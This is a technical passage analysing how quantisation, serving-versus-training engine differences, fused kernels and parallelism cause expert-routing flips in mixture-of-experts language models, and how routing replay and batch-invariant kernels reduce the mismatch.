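If only bf16 scores are available, the bins need to match the spacing between bf16 values. If that spacing is 0.0156 nats, about a third of 0.01-nat bins would be empty, and the gaps would look like a property of the model. Each bin should cover the same whole number of steps, and exact ties should be counted separately. Matching the bins is harder if the logits vary in size, because the step then differs between decisions.

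A logarithmic scale spreads out the small margins, which a linear scale squeezes into the first bin or two. But a logarithmic axis cannot show zero, so a plot may omit every exact tie. A table of the share of margins below successively smaller thresholds includes them. If the density near zero is constant, the share should fall about tenfold each time the threshold does, as it does for exact scores in the table above. If the share stops falling as the threshold shrinks, that is a sign of ties.

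### How many expert sets change under compression

Felicio reports that compression changed the expert set in 40% to 57% of routing decisions, but it is unclear whether this range is for 8-bit copies, 4-bit copies or both. The range appears in a clause about 8-bit copies, but the sentence ends with "at 4 bits".

*Launch-Bound and Substitutable* provides a check because it measured the same two model families at 8 and 4 bits. At 8 bits, compression replaced an average of 0.22 experts per decision in OLMoE and 0.32 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, out of eight selected. Each changed set has at least one replaced expert, so at most 22% of the sets changed in OLMoE and 32% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. At 4 bits, the average numbers of replaced experts were 0.53 and 0.80.

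The paper also gives the average Jaccard distance, which is the share of experts in either set that aren't in both. Replacing one expert of eight gives a distance of 2/9, and replacing two gives 4/10, so two replacements in one decision add less to the distance than one replacement in each of two decisions. The two averages together therefore limit the share of changed sets to a fairly narrow range:

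| Model | Sets changed at 8 bits | Sets changed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 21–22% | 46–50% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28–30% | 54–70% |

The range of 40% to 57% is consistent with 4-bit weights but much too high for 8-bit weights. The comparison isn't exact, because *Launch-Bound and Substitutable* used different text and a different compression method. That method also quantized these models' routers and, at 8 bits, most of their activations, which should raise the number of changed sets. This makes it even less likely that 8-bit weights alone changed 40% of the sets. In OLMoE at 4 bits, leaving the routers in 16-bit precision reduced the average Jaccard distance by 20%, so most of the changes came from errors in the hidden states that reached the routers.

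At this level of disturbance, the formula for a single pair of competing experts no longer works. If the gap between the eighth and ninth experts is equally likely to grow or shrink, those two can change places in at most half of decisions, so a rate of 57% means other experts must also cross the cut-off.

Experts that cross the selection cutoff usually start close to it. In OLMoE, *Launch-Bound and Substitutable* found that nearly all changes involved the eighth and ninth ranks and that the top few experts almost never changed. Even under much stronger compression, experts that drop out usually stay fairly close to the cutoff. *EAC-MoE* (2025) compared DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which picks 6 of 64 experts, with a 2-bit copy. Of the experts that dropped out of the selected set, 95.9% still ranked in the top 16.

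*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a much higher rate for a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B with an unchanged router. The top-ranked expert differed from the original's for 31% of tokens, and the set of eight differed for 87%. The 31% is an average over layers, which ranged from about 22% to 40%. The 87% is probably also a layer average, in which case it exceeds even the 70% limit in the table. The frequent changes at the top of the ranking suggest that the hidden states in this copy were much further from the original's. The different compression method, AWQ, and the choice of text may each account for part of the difference.

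These rates don't predict how often two programs with the same weights would choose different experts, because changing the kernel should disturb the scores much less than rounding the weights to 4 bits. SGLang and Megatron, for example, differed on about 10% of expert sets. The margins are more widely useful because they describe the uncompressed model.

### Output tokens with the routing held fixed

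A changed expert set doesn't necessarily change the model's most probable next token. To find out how many of the changed tokens were due to routing, Felicio scored every altered copy twice, first with its routers working normally and then with every router logit replaced by the one from the original model. In the second run, the copy selected the same experts and used the same gating weights as the original, while everything else stayed compressed. The drop in changed tokens from the first run to the second is the number due to routing.

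Routing accounted for 7% to 15% of the changed tokens at 4 bits and 48% to 66% at 8 bits. These shares include the effect of small changes in the gating weights, which occur even when the same experts are selected, so expert flips alone may account for somewhat less.

The share can rise even though fewer experts change at 8 bits, because the other errors shrink faster. For the dense models in Felicio's main study, the median KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved, was 0.108 nats at 4 bits and 0.0009 at 8 bits. KL divergence grows with the square of the disturbance, so the disturbance fell about elevenfold. The number of replaced experts fell only about 2.5-fold between the 4-bit and 8-bit copies in *Launch-Bound and Substitutable*. Many margins are so small that a slight disturbance can close them, and each remaining flip still replaces one expert's whole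 output with another's.

A made-up example shows how this affects the share of changed tokens due to routing. Suppose that at 4 bits, ordinary errors typically move the gap between the two leading output tokens by 10 units, and routing changes move it by 5. If the two are independent, they combine to √(10² + 5²) = 11.2 units, and fixing the routing reduces this by 11%, to 10. At 8 bits, suppose that ordinary errors move the gap by 1 unit and routing changes move it by 2. Together they move it by 2.24 units, and fixing the routing reduces this by 55%, to 1. The number of changed tokens is roughly proportional to the movement of the gap, so routing would account for about 11% of changed tokens at 4 bits and 55% at 8 bits, even though its effect on the gap is less than half as large at 8 bits.

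Felicio notes that exact ties between bf16 router logits may also explain part of the routing share at 8 bits, because even the smallest disturbance can break them. Running the routers in fp32 would show how large that part is, but the experiment didn't do this.

Tokens that changed because of routing seemed to follow the same pattern as other changed tokens. In the main study, the share of changed tokens was close to the average total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the next-token probabilities. Fixing the routing altered the ratio between the two by a median of 1.5%, and by less than 10% in 73 of the 81 comparisons. A flip causes a sudden change inside a layer, but its effect on the output appears similar to that of other errors of the same size.

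Studies that measured the model's loss attribute different shares of the damage to changed routes. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, so a changed prediction can raise or lower it. *Launch-Bound and Substitutable* reversed the experiment, making the full-precision OLMoE use the expert choices of its 4-bit copy. The loss rose from 2.2767 to 2.2790. The 4-bit copy's loss was 2.3633, so the changed routes alone reproduced only 2.7% of its increase over the full-precision model. As a control, the same program replayed the full-precision model's own routes, which left the loss unchanged.

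Gu (2026), in *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It*, estimates that routing accounts for at least 11.5% to 12.3% of the increase in OLMoE's loss when the expert weights are compressed to 4 or 3 bits. Like Felicio, Gu measures the effect by restoring the original routes in the compressed model. The result may differ from that of adding changed routes to an otherwise intact model, because how much a different expert raises the loss can depend on errors already in the hidden state.

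## The same model in a serving engine and a training engine

Reinforcement learning often runs one model in two programs. A serving engine, built for speed, generates answers to a set of problems, and a checker scores them. A training engine then runs the same tokens through the model again to compute the probability of each token, which is used to update the weights. Until the first update, both engines hold the same weights, so any difference in routing comes from the programs.

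Ma and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B in SGLang and Megatron on the same answers to mathematics problems and compared the routing. The comparison covers about 20 million tokens and 48 layers, or almost a billion routing decisions. The expert set differed in about 10% of these decisions. It differed in at least one layer for 94% of tokens, and the paper reports that about six routers per token differed on average.

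### What the three figures count

The 10% flip rate and the 94% any-layer rate both come from histograms. The first histogram groups routing decisions by how many experts differ between the engines, and about 90% of decisions have no difference. The second groups tokens by their total number of differences over all 48 layers, and 6% of tokens have none. A third histogram averages these totals over the tokens in each answer.

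The "six routers" are harder to interpret, but they are probably replaced experts, added up over all layers. If they were the layers in which the average token has flips, there would be only 4.8 of them, which is 10% of 48. In an appendix, Ma and colleagues define a token's discrepancy as the difference in selected experts, with a maximum equal to the number of layers times the number of experts chosen per layer. That maximum is 384 for this model, whereas a count of layers couldn't exceed 48.

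On this reading, the figures fit together. Six replacements over 4.8 flips is 1.25 per flip, so at least three quarters of flips replace just one expert. The same data give very different percentages depending on the measure:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Expert sets changed | about 10% |
| Share of the 384 slots replaced | 1.6% |
| Share of on/off states changed | 0.2% |
| Tokens with a flip in any layer | 94% |

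If the six really are routers, the flip rate is 12.5%, and "about 10%" is a loose rounding.

About 94% of tokens have an expert flip in at least one layer, so only about one token in 17 takes the same route through the model in both engines. This any-layer rate matters most to someone who wants a token's whole route. It is lower than the 99.4% that independent flips would give, because flips tend to fall on the same tokens.

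### Differences between layers and tokens

Ma and colleagues report a mean difference between the two engines of 0.0193 in layer 0, where both start from the same token vectors. The difference grows with depth to 0.2104 in layer 36, then drops in the last few layers.

The unit is again unclear, but it is probably the number of replaced experts per decision, since six replacements over 48 layers average 0.125 per layer, which lies within the reported range. On that reading, at most 1.9% of expert sets changed in layer 0 and at most 21% in layer 36, because each flip replaces at least one expert. If the unit is instead the share of expert sets that changed, these percentages are the flip rates. The unit is unlikely to be the share of the eight slots that changed, because even 0.0193 in every layer would add up to 7.4 replaced experts per token, more than the six above.

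Tokens used in calculations have the most differences. Among tokens that make up at least 0.02% of the text, "0" has the highest average, 17.0, and the other nine digits all average at least 14.3, compared with about 6 for the average token. The tokens "frac" and "cdot", which come from commands for typesetting fractions and multiplication signs, average 16.6 and 15.9. Some ordinary words also rank high, including "least" at 15.1.

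Ma and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that hidden states change more sharply during a calculation, which makes the routing less stable. The digits might have larger numerical errors, or they might have smaller router margins. Recording the selection scores in both engines would distinguish the two. The 10% comes from text full of digits, so the flip rate for ordinary prose could be lower.

### The size of the disagreement

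Changing the engine replaced about 0.125 experts per decision. In *Launch-Bound and Substitutable*, compressing the same model to 8 bits replaced 0.32. The studies used different text, but their results suggest that changing the engine can replace more than a third as many experts as 8-bit compression does, even though the weights stay the same.

The numerical errors behind these flips may still be small. A flip rate of 10% requires Gaussian noise of 0.014 to 0.024 nats per score, about one bf16 step for scores between 2 and 4, if the margins follow an exponential distribution with a median in the range that Felicio found and only the two experts at the cut-off compete. Ma and colleagues don't report margins, so the distribution and its median are assumptions. The estimate is rough because it treats all layers alike, although the reported differences vary about elevenfold between layers.

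It is also unclear how much of the 10% comes from changing engines. Ma and colleagues state in their abstract that repeated passes under identical conditions can select different experts. The claim remains in the current version of the paper, but without measurements to support it. Zheng, Lin and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) similarly write in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* that operators of serving engines often turn off batch-invariant kernels to gain speed, so the same input can produce different outputs. Their paper doesn't report flip rates either.

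The claim is plausible, given that Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different texts from one prompt. But the 10% is hard to interpret without a flip rate for each engine against itself. If changing the batches alone flipped 8% of SGLang's decisions, replacing it with Megatron would add little. If that flipped only 0.1%, nearly all of the flips would come from the change of engine. Measuring this requires repeating the run twice in each engine, once with the same batches and once with different ones.

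### How routing replay works

Routing replay makes the training engine use the experts that the serving engine chose. SGLang records the indices of the eight experts for every token and layer. Megatron still computes its own router scores, but it uses the recorded experts instead of selecting the top eight. It then calculates the gating weights from its own scores for those eight experts, so training can still adjust the router.

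In the toy layer, the second program swapped the scores of B and C. Replay would make that program run B instead of switching to C, and B's gating weight would fall only slightly, from 0.321 to 0.319.

The training engine must also replay the routes of all earlier tokens in the text. The experts chosen for those tokens affect the vectors that later tokens read through attention, so replaying only the current token's route would leave some of the disagreement. In a test over ten training steps, replay added only 3.45% to the time per token.

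### The effect of replay on the output

To see how much flips affect the model's predictions, Ma and colleagues compared the token probabilities from the two engines with and without replay. The KL divergence was 1.535 × 10⁻³ without replay and 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ with it, a reduction of 51%. For a dense model, the divergence was 6.4 × 10⁻⁴.

If Qwen3-30B-A3B would match the dense model without flips, its excess divergence was 8.95 × 10⁻⁴, and replay removed 7.85 × 10⁻⁴ of that, or 88%. However, the dense model is a different model, so its divergence may not be the right baseline. An appendix gives results for five dense Qwen3 models trained to reason at length. In the same set of tests, Qwen3-30B-A3B went from 1.548 × 10⁻³ to 7.35 × 10⁻⁴ with replay, and the share of the excess removed depends heavily on which dense model serves as the baseline:

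| Dense baseline | KL divergence (×10⁻³) | Share of the excess removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.755 | 103% |
| 1.7B | 0.939 | 134% |
| 4B | 0.645 | 90% |
| 8B | 0.647 | 90% |
| 32B | 0.871 | 120% |

A share above 100% means the model with replay had lower divergence than the dense model. The reduction of about half doesn't depend on a dense baseline, so it is the safer figure to quote.

Replay also reduced the mismatch between the two engines in three other MoE models. The next table gives the KL divergence between them and the number of tokens per million whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of two. Ma and colleagues had fine-tuned DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Mixtral before the test.

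| Model | KL (×10⁻³), no replay | KL (×10⁻³), replay | Large differences per million, no replay | Large differences per million, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.37 | 0.70 | 254 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 4.06 | 1.17 | 2,250 | 216 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.03 | 0.50 | 98 | 1.1 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B | 0.37 | 0.19 | 17 | 0.7 |

Replay reduced the KL divergence by 48% to 71%, but it reduced the number of large differences by a factor of 10 to 90. Flips therefore seem to cause most of the large differences, while ordinary rounding causes many small ones that replay doesn't remove.

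A mixture-of-experts model can be more consistent than a dense one. Even without replay, Moonlight, which uses a sigmoid router with 64 experts, had a lower KL divergence than any of the dense Qwen3 models. The paper doesn't give Moonlight's flip rate, so we can't tell whether it had fewer flips or whether its flips mattered less.

### Flips caused by changed weights

During reinforcement learning, expert sets also change because the weights change. A trainer often splits a batch of answers into smaller groups and updates the weights after each group, so by the last group its weights differ from those used to generate the answers.

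Zheng and colleagues separate the effect of changing engines from the effect of a weight update by splitting a ratio of token probabilities into two factors. Suppose the serving engine gave a token a probability of 0.20, the training engine gives it 0.18 with the same weights, and an update raises this to 0.27. The total ratio is 0.27/0.20, or 1.35. The change of engine contributes a factor of 0.18/0.20, or 0.9, and the update contributes 0.27/0.18, or 1.5.

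The same comparisons separate the causes of expert flips:

| One run | Other run | Cause of flips |
|---|---|---|
| Serving engine, old weights | Training engine, old weights | Implementation |
| Training engine, old weights | Training engine, new weights | Weight update |
| Serving engine, old weights | Training engine, new weights | Both |

The 10% belongs in the first row because neither engine had updated the model. Isolating the effect of an update also requires the training engine to give the same result when it repeats a run with unchanged weights.

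When serving and training run at the same time, flips caused by weight updates are easy to confuse with flips caused by implementation differences. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which the serving engine receives new weights after every two updates, so its weights can be up to two updates old. Comparing its recorded routes with those from the latest weights would count both kinds of flips. To measure only the implementation flips, a researcher has to save the old weights and load them into the training engine. ZAYA1-8B picks one of 16 experts per layer, so any flip replaces the layer's entire expert output.

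An earlier form of routing replay prevents only the flips caused by weight updates. It records the experts that the training engine selects before the first update and reuses them during later ones, so the training and serving engines can still disagree. Replaying the serving engine's routes removes both kinds of flips, because the training engine uses the experts recorded from the serving engine before and after each update.

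If the weights are updated partway through an answer, the serving engine usually discards its stored attention vectors and processes the first part of the answer again with the new weights, which can change the routes. Tokens written before the update depend on the old routes, but later tokens depend on the new routes for the first part, so no single pass can reproduce both. Ma and colleagues describe several solutions, including training on the two parts separately or making the serving engine reuse the old routes when it reprocesses the first part.

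Freezing the router's weights doesn't solve the problem either, because updates to other layers still change the hidden states that reach the router, and the engines still round differently. When Ma and colleagues froze the router during training, the model's performance still collapsed after about 120 steps.

### Replay and the stability of training

Ma and colleagues found that replaying the serving engine's routes prevented such collapses. With one update per batch, three runs without replay collapsed within 105 steps, while runs with replay lasted the full 180. In one of the collapsed runs, the two engines' probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for over 10% of tokens after 60 steps. With replay, that share stayed below 0.01%.

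For the released Qwen3-30B-A3B, before this training, the share was only about 0.025%. Training can therefore make a model far more sensitive to the choice of engine, and a flip rate measured beforehand may not hold later. The tests during training tracked probabilities, so they don't show whether flips became more common or each flip had a larger effect.

Zheng and colleagues got a different result with a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. With one update per batch, replay reduced the KL divergence between the engines but didn't improve the model's scores. Weighting each token by the ratio of its probabilities in the two engines kept training stable. Without this correction, training collapsed quickly even with replay.

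They offer two possible reasons for the disagreement. The earlier experiments lasted at most 180 steps, and they used bf16 for serving, whereas Zheng and colleagues served the model in an 8-bit format and trained it in bf16. Replay removes flips but not the other errors that come from the 8-bit format. Felicio's results are consistent with this, since routing accounted for a smaller share of changed tokens when the other errors were larger. But neither team tested both formats under otherwise equal conditions, so the explanation remains unconfirmed.

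Replay also has a drawback for training, because it optimises the model with experts that the model's own router might not select. This drawback may outweigh the benefit when the weights change little between updates. With two updates per batch, Zheng and colleagues got better results from replaying the training engine's routes, which leaves the first update unaffected. With four or eight updates, replaying the serving engine's routes worked better.

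RadixArk makes replay optional in Miles and left it off when training GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters. Its report cites the collapses that Ma and colleagues observed but gives no flip rate of its own. RadixArk warns that replay may have little effect when serving and training run at the same time, because many other differences between the engines remain.

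## Optimised serving kernels compared with plain kernels

SGLang and Megatron differ in so many kernels that we can learn little about any particular one from their 10% flip rate. Fireworks AI, a company that serves and trains open-weight models, made a narrower comparison by keeping the same serving engine and switching off its optimisations. It tested Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI, and measured how far the output probabilities moved. The results show which code changes can affect the routers, but not how many expert sets change.

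*Training-Inference Parity in MoE Models*, an April 2026 post on Jianyu Huang's blog, covers the same work. Its test design is the same and its results match to the last digit, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Fireworks AI's post wrongly gives the model 256 experts and 58 MoE layers. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K2.5*, lists 384 experts, of which the router picks 8, and 61 layers, of which one is dense, so 60 layers have routers. NVIDIA (2026) gives the same numbers as the model card. Fireworks AI's figures probably come from DeepSeek-V3, which picks 8 of 256 experts (*Assembly of Experts*, 2025) and has three dense layers out of 61. The mistake doesn't affect the measured divergences.

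### What the fused kernels combine

When several GPUs share a model, each computes part of a layer's output. At the end of an MoE layer, plain code runs four kernels:

1. Multiply the output of each chosen expert by its gating weight and add up the results.
2. Add the output of the shared expert, which runs on every token.
3. Add up the partial results from all the GPUs. This operation is an all-reduce.
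4. Add the hidden state from before the experts (the residual) and normalise the total.

The fused kernel does all of this in one step, so it doesn't write intermediate results to memory and read them back. Its output goes to the next layer's attention, so it can only affect routing from the next layer onwards. A second fused kernel runs after attention and combines the all-reduce with the residual addition and the normalisation. In models of this type, its output goes to the same layer's router.

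Fusion can change the order of addition in the all-reduce. Training programs typically use NVIDIA's NCCL library, which can pass partial sums around a ring of GPUs. This method splits the vector into one piece per GPU and starts summing each piece at a different GPU. In the serving kernel, every GPU instead reads all the partial results and adds them in one fixed order.

Both methods keep the running sum in fp32, but bf16 makes the effect easier to see. Suppose the partial results from four GPUs are 256, 1, 1 and 1 for every coordinate, so the exact sum is 259:

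| Piece of the vector | Order in the ring | Ring result | Fixed-order result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 256 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 256 | 256 |
| Second | 1 + 256 + 1 + 1 | 256 | 256 |
| Third | 1 + 1 + 256 + 1 | 260 | 256 |
| Fourth | 1 + 1 + 1 + 256 | 260 | 256 |

### From the sum of squares to the router

The normalisation, called RMSNorm, divides each coordinate by the root mean square of the whole vector and multiplies it by a learned weight w:

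yᵢ = wᵢ xᵢ / √(mean of xⱼ² over all j)

Kimi K2.5's hidden state has 7,168 coordinates, so the kernel adds up 7,168 squares. It divides them among many threads, and each thread adds up its own share. The threads work in groups of 32 called warps, and those in a warp combine their sums in five rounds. Thread 0, for example, exchanges sums with thread 16 in the first round, then with threads 8, 4, 2 and 1. The kernel then adds up the totals from all the warps.

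The number of threads determines which squares the kernel adds first. Each thread would start with 28 squares if there were 256 threads, or 7 if there were 1,024. A separate normalisation kernel can use the thread layout that suits it best, but a fused kernel has to use one that suits the all-reduce. One layout might compute (a + b) + (c + d) and the other (a + c) + (b + d). For a vector with coordinates 16, 1, 2 and 1, the squares are 256, 1, 4 and 1, and in bf16 the two layouts give sums of 260 and 262. The root mean square is then 8.06 or 8.09, so all four normalised coordinates differ by 0.4%.

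Scaling every coordinate by the same factor can't change the expert set if the router has no bias, because the scores and the margin all scale by that factor and the order stays the same. Neither post mentions this. A flip requires the experts' scores to change by different factors, which can happen when the program rounds the normalised vector to bf16. Most coordinates round to the same number as before, but one near the midpoint between two bf16 values can move by a whole step, which affects each expert's score differently.

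Such cases are rare when the kernel adds the squares in fp32. If the scale changes by one part in ten million, about one coordinate in 54,000 rounds differently, so at any one layer only about one token in eight has any changed coordinate. If the router's logits are around 1, that change would typically move each of them by less than 0.0001 nats. The median margins that Felicio measured in two other models were at least 0.047 nats. A different thread layout in one normalisation should therefore rarely cause a flip by itself. Fireworks AI likewise concludes that no single fusion causes a large divergence and that small errors build up over many layers.

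The rounding that fusion can skip may matter more than the order of addition. If the separate all-reduce kernel stores its result in bf16, it rounds every coordinate before the normalisation, and the fused kernel doesn't. Fireworks AI doesn't state the storage format and attributes the drift entirely to the order of addition.

### The measured divergence

Fireworks AI used 25 prompts with 200 generated tokens each, or 5,000 tokens in all. It compared the token probabilities with those from a reference run that had all fusions switched off. Its measure was k3, an estimate of the KL divergence. If r is the ratio of a token's two probabilities, then

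k3 = r − 1 − ln r

This is zero when the probabilities are equal and positive otherwise.

| Configuration | Mean k3 |
|---|---|
| All fusions off | 0.000070 |
| MLP fusion on, all-reduce fusions off | 0.000193 |

The first row appears to compare the reference configuration with itself, and Fireworks AI treats it as the noise floor. For small differences, k3 is about half the square of the change in log probability, so the two values correspond to typical changes of 1.2% and 2.0% in a token's probability. Fireworks AI accepts any k3 value below 0.001, which corresponds to a change of 4.5%.

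The MLP fusion joins weight matrices in a feed-forward network, so that one larger multiplication replaces several smaller ones. cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library, may then split the sums differently. Fireworks AI does not report separate figures for the fused kernels that include the all-reduce, so their effect on the output is unknown.

Even the increase from the MLP fusion could come from as few as two tokens. It adds up to 0.62 across 5,000 tokens, and a token whose probability doubles contributes 0.31. In the comparison of SGLang and Megatron, the probabilities of 254 tokens per million, or about one in 4,000, differed by more than a factor of two. Fireworks AI doesn't report how the divergence varied between prompts or tokens.

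These values can't be converted into a flip rate, because rounding also changes the output of models without routers. The dense model that Ma and colleagues tested had a KL divergence of 0.00064 between engines, more than three times the larger value for Kimi K2.5. A small divergence could mean few flips or many flips with little effect. To tell which, Fireworks AI would have to record the expert sets in both configurations. Both posts include a warning that flips cascade through the layers, but neither includes a count of them. In Huang's example, two experts with illustrative scores of 0.51 and 0.49 change places.

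The remedy for Kimi K2.5 is to give each fusion its own switch, so that people training a model can turn off the fusions that cause too much drift and people who only need fast answers can leave them on.

### Rounding when the experts' outputs are added

Fireworks AI found a much larger divergence in Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an MoE model that also processes images. It compared its own training program with the version in Transformers, Hugging Face's model library. The mean k3 for text tokens was 0.005, five times the limit it used for Kimi K2.5. The mean for image tokens was 0.296, about what k3 would be if every token's probability doubled. Replacing only the MoE blocks in its program with those from Transformers brought both values to 0.000.

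Transformers and Fireworks AI's program round at different points when they combine the experts' outputs. Transformers multiplies each output by an fp32 gating weight, rounds the product to bf16 and keeps the running sum in bf16. Fireworks AI's program keeps all eight products and their sum in fp32 and rounds once at the end. Suppose the first expert contributes 1 and the other seven contribute 0.003 each. In bf16, each 0.003 is too small to change the running sum, which stays at 1. The fp32 sum is 1.021, which rounds to 1.0234 in bf16. Summing in fp32 is more accurate, but a program has to round in the same places as the reference to match its output.

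The block replacement doesn't prove that this sum caused the whole divergence, because an MoE block normally also includes the router. In another test, Fireworks AI fed the hidden states from Transformers into each of its own layers separately and found almost no difference. The divergence for image tokens appeared only after about 40 layers in sequence. Small errors had therefore built up and may have caused some routers to choose different experts. Running the two summation methods with the same expert sets would show how much of the divergence came from routing.

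### Changes to gating weights in vLLM

Changing how a program applies gating weights can't alter routing in the same layer, because the router has already chosen the experts. Developers of vLLM, a widely used serving engine, made several such changes around the start of 2026. Pull request 31676 left the multiplication by the gating weight outside fp32, and 31931 moved it back into fp32. A third, 31962, followed on 12 January. According to an automated review on GitHub, the kernel now scales the result to undo the compression of the weights, adds any bias and multiplies by the gating weight, all in fp32, then rounds once.

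For example, suppose an expert's output is 1.2530 and its gating weight is 0.3210. Their product in fp32 is 0.4022, which rounds to 0.4023 in bf16. If the program first rounds both numbers to bf16, it multiplies 1.2500 by 0.3203 and gets 0.4004, one bf16 step lower.

The difference reaches the routers in later layers, both for this token and, through attention, for later tokens. With teacher forcing, the first MoE layer's routing stays the same for every token. If expert sets differ in that layer, something else must be the cause.

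Changing the precision of the scores can have a more direct effect. Another vLLM pull request on GitHub (February 2026) removed a forced conversion of router logits to fp32 in the code for NVIDIA's Nemotron-H models. If the program then applies a sigmoid or adds a bias in bf16, two different scores can become equal or change order, which can change the expert set in the same layer.

### The number of GPUs and the batch size

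Two copies of the same engine can also give different results if they run on different numbers of GPUs. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, trace this to tensor parallelism, which splits weight matrices across GPUs. Some matrices are split by output, so each GPU computes complete sums and the number of GPUs doesn't affect the result. Others are split by input, so each GPU computes part of every sum and an all-reduce adds up the parts. The last matrix multiplication in attention is split by input, so the number of GPUs can affect the router's input in the same layer.

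Zhang and colleagues' solution is to add neighbouring parts in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. Each GPU computes one branch of this tree, and the all-reduce combines the branches in the same pattern. The next table shows the sum of 256, 1, 1 and 1 in bf16 when ordinary kernels add from left to right on each GPU.

| Number of GPUs | Ordinary kernels | Tree-based kernels |
|---|---|---|
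| 1 | 256 | 258 |
| 2 | 258 | 258 |
| 4 | 256 or 260 | 258 |

The tree-based result is always the same, though it is also inexact. The real kernels add blocks of products, and the proof requires the number of GPUs to be a power of two.

Zhang and colleagues used a fixed random seed to generate answers to competition mathematics problems in 12 configurations, combining 1, 2, 4 or 8 GPUs with three batch sizes. With ordinary kernels, Qwen3-8B, a dense model, gave 12 different answers to each problem. Batch-invariant kernels, whose results for one text don't depend on the batch size, reduced the average number of different answers per problem to 7.87. Adding the tree-based kernels reduced it to one.

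The batch-invariant kernels gave the same answer at every batch size on one or two GPUs, but not on four or eight. This should give 8 different answers in total, one each for one and two GPUs and three each for four and eight, which is close to the measured 7.87. With two GPUs, the all-reduce adds only two numbers, and a + b always equals b + a. A ring all-reduce would explain the failure with more GPUs. The batch size determines where the ring cuts the data, so the same token's coordinates can fall into different pieces and be added in different orders. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

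Thinking Machines Lab describes how to make each kernel batch-invariant. For RMSNorm, the simplest way is to have one GPU core add up all of a token's squares, even if a small batch leaves other cores idle. For matrix multiplication, the lab uses one kernel configuration for every batch size, which makes the multiplication about 20% slower.

The kernel must split attention over a long text into pieces to run fast. It fixes the size of each piece instead of the number of pieces, so it always splits 1,000 earlier tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. An ordinary kernel might use four pieces of 250 for one batch and a different split for another.

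### What identical kernels remove and what they cost

If every operation before a router gives bit-for-bit the same result in two runs, the selection scores are identical. If both runs also break ties the same way, the flip rate is exactly zero, however small the margins are.

Batch-invariant kernels prevent expert flips caused by changes in batch size if they cover the whole forward pass. With them, Thinking Machines Lab got the same answer from Qwen3-235B-A22B in all 1,000 runs, compared with 80 distinct answers without them. The test didn't record routes, and identical text doesn't prove that there were no flips, because a flip can leave the most probable token unchanged.

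Getting identical results from two engines takes more work. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B in vLLM on four GPUs and in a training program without tensor parallelism, and got identical probabilities for every token. Besides using the tree-based kernels, they gave both programs the same kernels for attention, normalisation and the other operations. They also made vLLM use the same attention kernel for reading a prompt and for generating text.

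An engine's scheduling can still cause differences. vLLM may split a long prompt into chunks, depending on the available memory, which changes the order of the calculations. Zhang and colleagues found that when memory was short, even repeated runs could differ, and batch-invariant kernels didn't fully solve the problem on a single GPU. For one large model, they had to process one text at a time.

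They tested only dense models. An MoE model also needs consistent kernels for the router, the experts and the sum of the experts' outputs. In *frontier lab training infrastructure as a service*, a page advertising such a system, Fireworks AI points to DeepSeek's DeepGEMM library, which includes batch-invariant matrix multiplications for experts. The company acknowledges that batch-invariant kernels don't guarantee that the whole system is batch-invariant.

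The extra computing time varies with the workload and the quality of the kernels. On one GPU running Qwen3-8B, Thinking Machines Lab's first version took 55 seconds for 1,000 short answers, compared with 26 seconds for ordinary vLLM. A better attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, 62% more than ordinary vLLM. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of the same model on four GPUs, batch-invariant kernels added 10% to 33% to the running time. Adding the tree-based kernels brought the total increase to between 22% and 63%. Much of the added time comes from the tree-based matrix multiplication, which Zhang and colleagues haven't fully optimised. It reaches at most 63% of cuBLAS's speed in bf16.

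## A quantised attention cache with the routing held fixed

A flip rate measures how often two runs choose different experts, but not how the changed choices affect the model's loss. To measure that effect, a researcher has to change the routes while leaving the rest of the computation alone, and then keep the routes fixed while changing the rest. Gu did both with OLMoE-1B-7B, rounding the attention cache to 4 bits to disturb the computation. Changed routes accounted for 23% to 31% of the rise in loss, and flips lowered the loss almost as often as they raised it.

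### How a rounded cache reaches the router

At each layer, attention computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the keys of earlier tokens and mixes their values in proportion to the match. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so programs store them in the attention cache, usually called the KV cache, instead of computing them again. In OLMoE the cache holds 4,096 numbers per token at each of 16 layers, which takes 131 kB per token in bf16 and about 33 kB at 4 bits.

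Gu split each key and value into slices, one per attention head, and rounded every number in a slice to the nearest multiple of a step. The step is the largest absolute value in the slice divided by 7. For a slice containing 1.40, 0.75, −0.28 and 0.06, the step is 0.20 and the rounded numbers are 1.40, 0.80, −0.20 and 0.00.

The mixed values become part of the hidden state that the same layer's router reads, so even the first layer's router gets a slightly different input. The routers' own weights and arithmetic stayed in bf16, so every flip in the 4-bit run came from a change in a router's input.

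### Four runs and what they cost

The experiment has four runs, which combine two caches (clean and 4-bit) with two sets of routes. In two of the runs, one with each cache, the router selects the experts. The other two runs swap those routes, so the 4-bit cache is used with the experts and gating weights from the clean run, and the clean cache with those from the 4-bit run. All four runs process the same text with teacher forcing. The main sample had 96 sequences from Wikipedia and web pages, with 18,432 scored tokens.

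Gu reports a total damage of 0.0757 nats per token, of which restoring the clean routes removed 0.0175. The other losses follow by subtraction:

| Attention cache | Routes | Loss above the clean run (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0 |
| Clean | From the 4-bit run | 0.0092 |
| 4-bit | Clean | 0.0582 |
| 4-bit | From the 4-bit run | 0.0757 |

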